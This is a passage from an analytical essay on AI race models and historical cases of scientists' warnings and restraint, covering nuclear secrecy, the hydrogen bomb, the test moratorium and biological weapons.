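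A side that is ahead can therefore pause for less time than its lead, provided it knows how long the lead is and uses the pause to make the technology safer. Both conditions are hard to meet. Amodei, for instance, could give only a rough range for the American lead over China.

A follower may take more or less than six months to close a six-month gap. Followers advance partly by drafting, or using what the leader has already shown, sold or released. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower six months behind that gets 81 per cent of its initial progress this way. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, because more of its progress would come from its own research, which speeds up as it adds chips and its AI systems improve.

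Gan took two of the model's inputs, the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and neither is a measurement of any country. Still, the wide difference between 12 months and 4.4 months shows that the length of a lead is a poor guide to how long a pause is safe unless one also knows how the follower makes progress.

Gan also finds that some domestic rules for slowing down lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one, because they let the follower catch up when the technology is most dangerous. This is a better argument against unilateral restraint than lost prestige or sales. It applies mainly to slowing late in the race, and is much weaker if the follower is slowing too.

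Even a mutual pause gives less protection as time passes. In the same scenario, both sides keep adding chips while they pause, so a follower that cheated after two years could reach the leader's level in 5.7 months instead of 12. The leader would have less than half as long to notice and respond, although its lead in capability would not have changed.

### Lone restraint without lopsided belief

Being ahead can also lead a state to hold back alone when both sides agree about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose between racing and pausing for maximum safety. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing slows a state down, but it may still win. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far apart the states are, both may pause, both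 may race, or they may face a trust dilemma. In a fourth case, "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Suppose that only the winner gains anything, that there is little technical uncertainty, and that the frontrunner would win an even contest 88 per cent of the time. Both states think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. The paper's formulas then imply that the frontrunner does better to pause even if the laggard races, since it would still win about 62 per cent of the time with much less danger. The laggard does better to race, because its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent.

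This weakens the conclusion that the critics' claim holds only if one side believes the warning more than the other. A true warning that both sides accepted completely could still lead the frontrunner to hold back alone. The frontrunner would be better off than if it had raced, but its rival would gain a real advantage, as the critics predict. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Subversion occurs only for some combinations of gap and cost, so the paper shows that this outcome is possible but not how often to expect it.

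In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader's slowdown can turn out better. The leader may pause until its rival or safety research catches up, and then both firms advance at a safe pace. If the rival races throughout, slowing down first leaves the leader worse off, but the loss can be small. In the paper's example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. The size of the loss depends on the numbers chosen, but the example shows that a leader can try restraint without risking everything on its rival's response.

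### What waiting is worth

In the game, Arden and Brack never learn anything new about the danger. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a developer that learns whether a technology is good or bad, both by expanding it and by waiting. Expansion is irreversible, so a developer that has gone slowly is better placed if bad news arrives. If the news is good, it has given up some of the gains.

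A regulator sets the pace because the developer may care too little about harm to others. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the developer can expand in each period and changes as evidence comes in. It proves that this limit gives the best guaranteed result for a regulator who doesn't know exactly what the developer knows or wants. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the limit later.

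The model has one developer and no rival, so no one can lose a lead by waiting. To see what a rival changes, suppose that a technology brings a gain of 10 if safe and a loss of 100 if unsafe, and has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. Launching now yields an average gain of 4.5. Waiting a year reduces the gain from a safe technology by a tenth, but the developer learns whether it is safe. A lone developer who waits therefore launches only if it is safe, for an average gain of 8.55.

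Now suppose the leader has a follower 18 months behind who will launch regardless. If the technology is safe, the leader waits, still gets there first and loses only the tenth. If it is unsafe, the leader stays out, but the follower launches anyway and everyone suffers. The leader's average falls to 3.55, worse than launching at once. Waiting is the better choice only if there is at least about a one-in-five chance that the follower will believe what the leader has found and stop. In a race, much of the value of learning that a technology is dangerous comes from being able to convince others, and a public warning is one way to try to convince them.

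Koh and Sanguanmoo think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and expansion had taught people a great deal. They are right that a pause would have given up some learning by doing. But they argue for caution because it keeps options open before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is, so a good outcome doesn't by itself show that pausing would have been a mistake.

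### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a state or company as a single decision-maker with one estimate of the risk. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that national decisions come from many people with their own interests, and that a governing party may put the next election ahead of the long term. This matters for public warnings because alarmed voters might force a government to hold back even though its leaders still believe the risk is 3 per cent. A warning might also fail to persuade a government to hold back when its leaders privately believe the risk is 30 per cent.

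The models also mostly leave out spying. A rival that steals a finished AI model can close a long gap cheaply, so a leader that thinks it has eight months for caution may have far fewer. The leader may also have choices other than racing and holding back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If such threats worked, a side that held back would not have to accept defeat, but the threats could also start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear.

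Many of the models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two matched sides but concedes that private companies and smaller states may also take part. It is harder to get everyone to hold back in a larger group. If ten rivals are each 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all of them will is only about 35 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues allow for more teams, and in their example with low enmity and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh argue, however, that the firms in their model would still all stop in a larger group, as long as each could immediately see the others stopping.

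Real people may also respond to something other than the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether human players choosing between safe and unsafe development react mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for it or their place in the race. As its title indicates, falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. If governments behave the same way, a warning will tend to restrain the leader more than the follower, which would support the critics. But a simplified game is weak evidence of how governments behave.

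## Warnings that made others build faster

In the game of Arden and Brack, a company that believed a warning became more willing to hold back. Physicists who believed the first warnings about an atomic bomb often concluded instead that if a uranium bomb was possible and Hitler might get one, their own side had to build it first. Where people respond like this, the second step of the critics' claim fails, because the warning leads them to race instead of holding back.

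### Szilárd's attempt at silence

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who fled Germany in 1933, thought of the nuclear chain reaction that year, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about the idea. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

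The discovery that uranium nuclei can split, announced in January 1939, gave Szilárd a plausible mechanism. If each splitting nucleus released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris group working on the question, that this might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He added that he would cable if physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!"

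By mid-March the Columbia physicists had estimated that each fission releases about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to delay printing them. On 31 March Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris and proposed that journals receive papers, to record who had been first, but not print them until it was safe. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

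The restraint was conditional. Eugene Wigner, another of the organisers, told the British that the Americans knew they could lose out if they held back while others published. The plan therefore depended on Joliot-Curie, who cabled back that he would publish. His team published its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission in *Nature* on 22 April, and Columbia released its papers too.

Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, but his group also had practical reasons. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They might lose funding for nuclear power if others published first, and they expected the private manuscripts to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken American news release had already led them to think the key result was out. Weart thinks a letter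 from Fermi or Bohr might have made the pact more believable. The pact failed much as restraint fails in a trust dilemma, because one party doubted the others.

The French figure persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the War Office that the first country to use the new explosive would have an unsurpassable advantage. Weart says that official research programmes followed in Britain and Germany and perhaps in the Soviet Union. But these scientists were responding to the French measurement, not to Szilárd's warning, which Joliot-Curie had kept to himself.

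Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* cites a *New York Times* headline of 30 April 1939 about a vision of the earth rocked by an isotope blast. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, later said that his government took an interest after hearing that the American military was funding atomic research. His explanation is doubtful, because the American military was not funding a bomb before the war. It also suited him, because it made the Germans look as if they had only been responding to the Americans.

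### The graphite measurement and the silent journals

Once war began in September 1939, British, French and German scientists withheld their work on fission, but Americans mostly went on publishing theirs. In February 1940 Szilárd asked the *Physical Review* not to print his own calculations for a nuclear reactor.

A more valuable secret followed that spring. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbs very few. When Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilárd. Later that year German scientists measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. According to Weart,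 publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Secrecy also hurt the British, who dismissed carbon as an unlikely choice.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published the first step towards making plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them, and within weeks American censorship was complete, without any government involvement. When Berkeley researchers discovered plutonium that winter, they submitted letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

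These physicists all continued their research but stopped publishing it, which protected their lead. Szilárd's campaign, itself a response to a warning, therefore put a rival at a disadvantage, the opposite of what critics of warnings fear.

But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the silence. Papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing in American journals, and he correctly inferred a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. The Nuclear Museum's page *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

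Spies probably mattered more than Flyorov's inference. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British government report concluding that a bomb was feasible. According to the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Moscow did nothing with it at first, partly because the Germans were advancing on the city and partly because Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Information about German work came in later. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Flyorov's inference shows that secrecy can work as a warning, but it was at most one of several causes of the Soviet project.

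Openness would not have been safer either. Holloway says two Soviet physicists based their estimate of how much uranium a bomb needs on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee in Britain who had wondered whether to publish it. In the February 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, the physicist argued for military work on the basis of recent research, most of it published abroad.

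Katja Grace's study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, examined how much Szilárd achieved. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report*, he caused many sensitive results to go unpublished and probably slowed the German project, on average over the ways events might have gone. This may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reads the study as finding limited or ambiguous success at best. That seems right for the war. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that Szilárd's longer legacy was the system of secrecy that grew out of his campaign and outlived the war.

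### The letter to Roosevelt

While Szilárd was trying to keep nuclear research secret from Germany, he also drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. In it, Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction might make powerful bombs possible and asked for government support. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter in October, and Roosevelt then set up a small advisory committee on uranium.

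Popular histories often treat this as the start of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein doubts that the letter had much effect on when the bomb was built. The committee paid for experiments, and by about 1941 American scientists had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs were too difficult to justify the effort. The British report changed their minds by saying that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, then took control of the work and accelerated it. Grace also found no sign that the committee caused this acceleration.

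The British report, however, had begun with another private warning. In 1940, Peierls and Otto Frisch wrote a memorandum showing that a bomb needed kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. They warned that Germany might already be developing one and that no shelter would protect against it. They thought the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb. Britain set up a committee to check their calculations, and that committee produced the report.

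The popular story that a private warning helped to start the first nuclear weapons programme is roughly correct, but the warning was the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, not the Einstein letter. Frisch and Peierls feared the bomb and wanted to have it anyway, much like the people who later founded AI companies because they were worried about AI. Keeping a warning out of the newspapers does not prevent this response, because a secret memo to a government at war reaches the people most able to build the weapon.

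### Racing a rival who was not racing

Germany never came close to building the bomb that Szilárd, Frisch and Peierls feared. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argues that well-meaning experts twice helped the United States race against an opponent that had decided not to compete.

The Germans considered a full bomb programme in 1942 but rejected it because it would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war, and materials and workers were scarce. Heisenberg also could not guarantee that a fission explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because a peacetime government would not easily have spent 0.4 per cent of national income on developing them in a single year.

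The second case is the "missile gap". In November 1957 the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. American intelligence agencies expected it to have several hundred by 1961 at the latest. That year, a new estimate put the Soviet number at four, when the United States had about 40. Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages but chosen not to build many. Belfield estimates that the scare brought the development and stockpiling of these missiles forward by around five years.

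His estimates are generous. By his own timeline, the United States was already testing a long-range missile in June 1957, five months before the Gaither Report. The alarm may therefore better explain how many missiles the country built than when it invented them. A decade's delay to the atomic bomb is even harder to defend, since Britain had decided to go ahead by 1941 and several countries had physicists working on the problem.

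Belfield concedes that the atomic scientists were arguably right to join the project, given what they knew. One reader objected that he had left out the possibility that their fears were correct, and another that he had chosen two cases that suited him. American officials also made the opposite mistake, expecting the Soviets to take about ten years to build an atomic bomb when they took four. Belfield accepted that he had not shown which mistake is more common, and said he meant the essay as a cautionary tale. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, 2022), published that summer, draws the more modest lesson that officials should be sceptical when someone announces a race.

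More troublingly, a warning about a rival can apparently start a programme that continues even after the fear proves unfounded. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb project left to deter, but no other scientist there did. American missile building did not slow after the 1961 estimate either.

These warnings also differ from the ones critics of AI pessimists complain about, which are public claims that a technology is too dangerous to build. The Gaither Report instead warned the government that the other side would have more missiles. Warning that a technology could kill us all favors restraint, while warning that a rival may get it first favors building faster, and the physicists of 1939 and 1940 gave both warnings at once.

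### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some physicists, including Edward Teller, called for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon uses a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei, and its power has no obvious limit. In October the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of American scientists, for advice.

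The committee, under Robert Oppenheimer, replied in a secret report dated 30 October. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, although they recommended producing more fission bombs. They disagreed about the form of restraint and attached two annexes. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, proposed unilateral restraint, writing that the United States should never build the weapon and could set an example by abstaining. If the Soviets built and used it, they argued, America's atomic bombs would be an adequate means of reprisal. In the minority annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say so publicly and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought physical detection would probably reveal a test by anyone who broke the pledge. This was closer to conditional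 restraint, but they did not say what the United States should do if Moscow refused.

President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. According to the usual account of his final meeting with advisers, he asked whether the Russians could build one, was told they could, and said this left him no choice. Four days later, twelve physicists, including Hans Bethe, issued a public warning in which they declared that no nation had the right to use such a bomb and asked the government to promise never to use it first. Truman did not make that promise. Several of the bomb's most eminent opponents, including Fermi and Bethe, later worked on it.

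Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and Beria from building it. He believed they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have exploited it. Sakharov was a junior theorist at the time and did not sit in Stalin's meetings, but other evidence supports him. The New York Review of Books says that Soviet work on the weapon began as soon as the first atomic bomb had gone off, months before Truman's announcement. *Research note*, an article in the journal *International Security*, adds that Soviet writers do not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus, and that Soviet decisions seem to have been responses to internal pressures.

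Herbert York, a former head of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. The first American hydrogen device exploded in November 1952. The Soviet test of August 1953 yielded only 400 kilotons, less than the largest American fission bomb. A Soviet weapon similar to the American design followed in November 1955 and yielded 1.6 megatons. York reasoned that if the Americans had begun only after the 1953 test, they would still have had a hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviets or soon afterwards.

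The actual American pace, 33 months from Truman's decision to the first test, gives a rough check. At that pace, an American program started in August 1953 would have produced a test in May 1956, six months after the Soviet one. The gap might have been longer, because the 1952 device was the size of a small building, whereas the Soviets dropped theirs from an aircraft. But the United States would have had a large stock of fission bombs and the bombers to deliver them during those months, so it is hard to see what Moscow could have done with its lead.

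Sakharov and York can both be right, though people often set them against each other. Sakharov argued that the Soviets would not have matched American restraint, and York argued that they would not have gained much from it. York had the advantage of hindsight. Nobody in Washington in January 1950 knew how long the Soviets would take, and Truman could reasonably have feared a wider gap. But the six members who signed the majority annex had already made the military half of York's argument without knowing the later dates.

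### When the warning itself is the information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *information hazard* for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Publishing the French neutron count created such a risk, because physicists everywhere learned from it that a chain reaction was likely. A warning can be hazardous even without technical details, because people with bad intentions can learn from it where to look.

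The best-known evidence is an April 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atif, both leaders of al-Qaeda. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message, which was found on a captured computer. Al-Zawahiri wrote that they had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. The two men began a small programme the following month.

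This evidence is unusually direct, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the story. But he was explaining where the idea had come from, which is only part of a motive. Harmouch (2026) writes that al-Qaeda's leaders had seen acquiring such weapons as an obligation years before the attacks of 2001, and that Osama bin Laden called it a religious duty. People with that ambition would probably have come across biological weapons sooner or later. The budget was only $2,000 to $4,000, which does not suggest that Western alarm had convinced them to commit much to the idea.

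The message is a better argument against careless warnings than against warnings in general. The claim that the weapons were easy to make caught al-Zawahiri's attention. An official asking for better disease surveillance or stricter laboratory security can usually explain why an outbreak would be terrible without saying how little skill an attacker needs. That is harder when the policy is needed only because the weapon is easy to make.

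### The four questions in each case

| Warning | Changed a decision? | Restraint? | Rival failed to match it? | Rival gained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilárd's secrecy campaign, 1939–40 (private) | Yes, briefly in 1939 and lastingly in 1940 | Only in publishing; research went on | The French refused in 1939; German scientists also held back work once war began | No; the graphite secret probably hurt Germany |
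| Einstein–Szilárd letter, 1939 (private) | Slightly | No, the reverse | Does not arise | No |
| Gaither Report, 1957 (private) | Probably, on the number of missiles | No, the reverse | Does not arise; the Soviets were building few | No |
| Advisory committee's report, 1949 (private) | No | It would have been | Almost certainly, if Sakharov is right | Probably little, if York is right |
| Physicists' statement, 1950 (public) | No | It would have limited use, not development | Unknown | No |
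| Western alarm about biological weapons, 1990s (public) | Perhaps, in al-Qaeda | No, the reverse | Does not arise | No known attack resulted |

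## Military restraint that the other side did not share

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 and gave up biological weapons in 1969, in both cases after public campaigns by scientists. The Soviet Union broke the halt in testing in 1961 with a very large series of explosions, and in the 1970s it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. These are the two strongest cases for critics of public warnings, although neither fits every step of their argument.

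### Fallout and the halt of 1958

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers expected. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Three years later the chemist Linus Pauling started a petition saying that every test spread more radioactive material over the whole world and damaged people's health. He presented it to the United Nations in January 1958 with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. The petition asked for an international agreement, not for one country to stop testing alone.

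President Eisenhower was unimpressed by the scientists' campaign, telling reporters in 1957 that it looked like "almost an organized affair". But fear of fallout had made testing unpopular around the world, and the Soviet Union took advantage in March 1958 by announcing that it would stop, just after finishing a series of tests. Eisenhower also had military reasons to consider a halt. His advisers expected that by the end of the year the United States would have tested warheads in every weight class it wanted. That summer, Soviet and Western scientists agreed on a system for monitoring a ban, according to the Hoover Institution. The warnings probably helped by making each new test harder to defend politically, but Eisenhower also needed testing less than before.

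On 22 August 1958, Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October while the two sides negotiated. William Ogle, a physicist who had helped run American tests since 1945, gives the fullest account of what followed in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). He writes that Khrushchev accepted the date for talks but not the suspension, and that Soviet tests went on until 3 November. After that, neither country tested for 34 months.

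The moratorium on nuclear testing was an unenforced mutual halt, though people often describe it as an American gesture that Moscow exploited. No treaty required it, and each side reserved the right to resume testing. At the end of 1959 the United States declared itself free to resume but promised to give notice first. A few days later Khrushchev pledged not to test unless Western countries did. France, an American ally, then exploded four nuclear devices in the Sahara, and the Soviet negotiator warned in 1961 that further French tests might compel his country to resume.

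By the summer of 1961 many Americans wanted to end the testing moratorium too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had been urging President Kennedy to resume nuclear testing since February, and in a July Gallup poll more than twice as many people supported resuming unilaterally as opposed it. Kennedy asked a group of scientists whether the Soviets were cheating. The Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing replied that it did not know whether the Soviets had tested secretly since November 1958. It thought no test was urgent enough to make a delay in deciding critical, but that an indefinite halt would be unwise.

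Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought that more testing might double the power per pound of the larger warheads but saw no strong military urgency. His view carries some weight because his laboratory's business was designing and testing bombs. Scientists at the rival Livermore laboratory were keener to test. A year earlier they had argued that the Soviets could easily test in secret underground, but now they insisted that underground tests would be inadequate for the United States, which should test in the atmosphere as soon as possible. In early August Kennedy decided to prepare for underground tests but not yet to hold any.

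### The Soviet series and the American response

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded its first device two days later. Ogle's history lists 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton, while later lists give 57 for the year. One was the largest bomb ever exploded. American analysts estimated its yield at 63 megatons at the time, but most sources now put it at about 50. A series on this scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviets must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva.

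The United States held its first underground test on 15 September. Officials had chosen the date before they knew what they could usefully test, and they told the laboratories that meeting the schedule mattered more than the measurements. Higher-yield tests in the Pacific began about seven months later, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. John Foster, Livermore's director, thought a technically meaningful series on the Soviet scale would take about a year to prepare.

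The halt had clearly slowed the Americans. They had dismantled most of their Pacific test site, and had disbanded the last of the task force that ran it only two months before the Soviet announcement. In Nevada they had spent money on tunnels but turned out to need vertical holes. As late as August 1961 officials refused to authorise drilling because they feared that the press would find out and the Soviets would accuse them of negotiating in bad faith. But some of the delay was political. Kennedy was reluctant to cause more fallout, and offered to ban atmospheric tests even after the Soviets had started theirs.

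Foster concluded in his foreword to Ogle's book that the Soviets could prepare elaborate tests in secret while the United States was "severely self-constrained". He was hardly neutral, having pressed Kennedy to resume testing before the Soviets did, but the book's details about dismantled equipment and missing cable support his conclusion. A halt can wear down the readiness of the side that trusts it, even when both sides fully comply for nearly three years.

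### What the tests gained

American experts first concluded that the Soviets had learned a lot from their tests. In January 1962 the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, a panel under Hans Bethe that studied debris from the explosions, reported that the tests showed highly sophisticated technology. Bethe had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and was not inclined to exaggerate Soviet progress to get more American tests. The panel judged that, for many sizes of warhead, Soviet designs gave as much power for their weight as anything the Americans could build from their 1958 results. One scientist who read the findings was more worried by what the Soviets had learned about high-altitude explosions, which matters for shooting down missiles.

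Bethe noted in *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group Meeting, October 4* that most of the simpler fission devices in the Soviet 1961 test series closely resembled ones the Soviets had tested in 1957 and 1958.

A military advantage is harder to find. By later counts, the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads in 1961 and the Soviet Union about 2,500. The Soviets had only a handful of the long-range missiles that the Gaither Report had warned about. They specialised in very large bombs, but against a missile in a hardened silo, better accuracy helps more than a bigger explosion. The United States did not lose a confrontation because of the tests, and the Soviets backed down over Cuba in October 1962.

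The gap does not seem to have lasted either. In February, the NSAM 205 Committee (1963), a government group that assessed Soviet weapons, concluded that Soviet advances below a megaton in the 1962 tests were not of major military significance. In August it said much the same about smaller fission weapons, though it credited the Soviets with better warheads for battlefield and defensive use. These reports mostly concern tests held after the United States had resumed testing, so they show how the two sides compared in 1963, not how much the Soviets gained from the surprise of 1961 alone.

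If neither side had stopped testing in 1958, both would have had three more years of tests. The Soviets therefore gained a head start of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing from the way the moratorium ended, and they used about two of those months. This was a real gain, and critics can fairly cite it, but it came from a mutual halt that the Soviets broke, and the scientists' petition was at most one reason for that halt.

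Kennedy announced the return to atmospheric testing in an address that the White House issued as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He said that both countries had joined the moratorium voluntarily and that the Soviets had secretly prepared for many months to break it (transcribed by Footage Farm, 1962). He concluded that the United States should never again offer an uninspected moratorium, but he did not rule out ever stopping tests.

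### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The American renunciation of germ weapons in 1969, which Bill Joy found hopeful, comes much closer to what the critics have in mind, because it was unilateral. The scientist most associated with it is Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who learned about the American programme while working for the government's arms control agency in 1963. He later recalled an officer telling him that germ weapons were a cheaper way to kill people than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a reason to get rid of them, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and had nothing to gain from showing poorer countries how to make a cheap substitute.

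Meselson and his colleagues gave warnings both publicly and privately. In 1967 they delivered to President Johnson a petition on chemical and biological weapons signed by about 5,000 scientists. Two years later, Meselson's former Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger was Nixon's national security adviser, and the administration was reviewing the whole policy. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* includes a 13-page paper from September 1969, marked for private circulation, in its list of key documents.

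On 25 November 1969 Nixon unconditionally gave up developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and limited research to defence. He said in public that the weapons had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable effects and might cause global epidemics, as scientists had been saying. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying in private, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

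Other motives also fit the timing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history by Ed Regis, mentions the criticism the United States faced at home and abroad for using herbicides in Vietnam. It also suggests that secret field trials had shown germ weapons could kill on a huge scale, and that Nixon wanted other countries to believe they could not. On this view, he renounced the weapons to discourage anyone from building a "poor man's atomic bomb".

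The usual contrast between the scientists' influence and strategic judgement is hard to sustain, because Meselson had been making the strategic argument since 1963. The later decision on toxins, the poisons that some organisms produce, makes his influence more believable. Nixon's announcement did not mention them. In January 1970 Meselson circulated a paper called *What Policy for Toxins?*, and in February Nixon renounced toxins too. However, members of Congress had also complained about the omission, and an archive of Meselson's papers will naturally make him prominent.

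The scientists probably did change Nixon's decision, or at least its timing and scope. But the argument that persuaded him was mainly that the United States would lose little by stopping. He felt safe with his nuclear arsenal, and the weapon he gave up would have helped weaker enemies more than the United States. This doesn't fit the critics' account, in which a leader hears the warnings and stops out of conscience.

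### The programme the Soviet Union kept

The Soviet Union was one of the sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. In 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines but did much of its work on weapons. The programme, which also included the military's own laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. They produced anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war, and tried to breed strains that would resist antibiotics.

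In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over the southern part of the city and the villages beyond. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, an explanation Meselson found plausible in the 1980s. In 1992 he led a team to the city that mapped where the victims had been and found that they were downwind of the plant. That year Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief during the leak, admitted that the military had caused it and that the Soviet programme had broken the treaty.

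The Soviet Union refused to match American restraint, lied about it and continued its biological weapons programme for two decades. It is less clear that American restraint was the reason. Reynolds and Kopel, in their reply to Joy, blamed Soviet confidence that the Americans would comply. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, gave nearly the opposite account. He said that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's renunciation was a fraud and that they were racing a hidden American programme. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no weapons work.

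Both accounts may be true, since the leaders who approved the programme could have been cynical while the scientists who carried it out believed they were defending their country. The technology was also changing. Biologists learned to transfer genes between organisms in the early 1970s, and an ambitious Soviet biologist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the leadership that the military must not ignore this. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, regardless of what the Americans were doing, so it might well have expanded the work even if Nixon had kept the American programme.

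American intelligence may have made Soviet disbelief worse. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and historian of the Cold War, argued in 2000 that the United States had used double agents to convince Moscow that it still had a secret biological programme. The aim would have been to make the Soviets waste money. Nobody has shown how seriously Moscow took these reports, and it had plenty of other reasons to be suspicious. But if Garthoff is right, the American government undermined its own renunciation by telling its rival that it was false. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines the unintended consequences of the renunciation, and this would be one of them.

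### What the germ weapons were worth

The Soviet Union ended up with a weapon that the United States did not have, but it is hard to say what the weapon was for. A government can't deter anyone with an arsenal it denies having, and acknowledging this one would have meant admitting to breaking the treaty. In an all-out war the germs might have killed millions of people, but Soviet nuclear missiles could already do that within half an hour, and the Americans would have retaliated with their own missiles.

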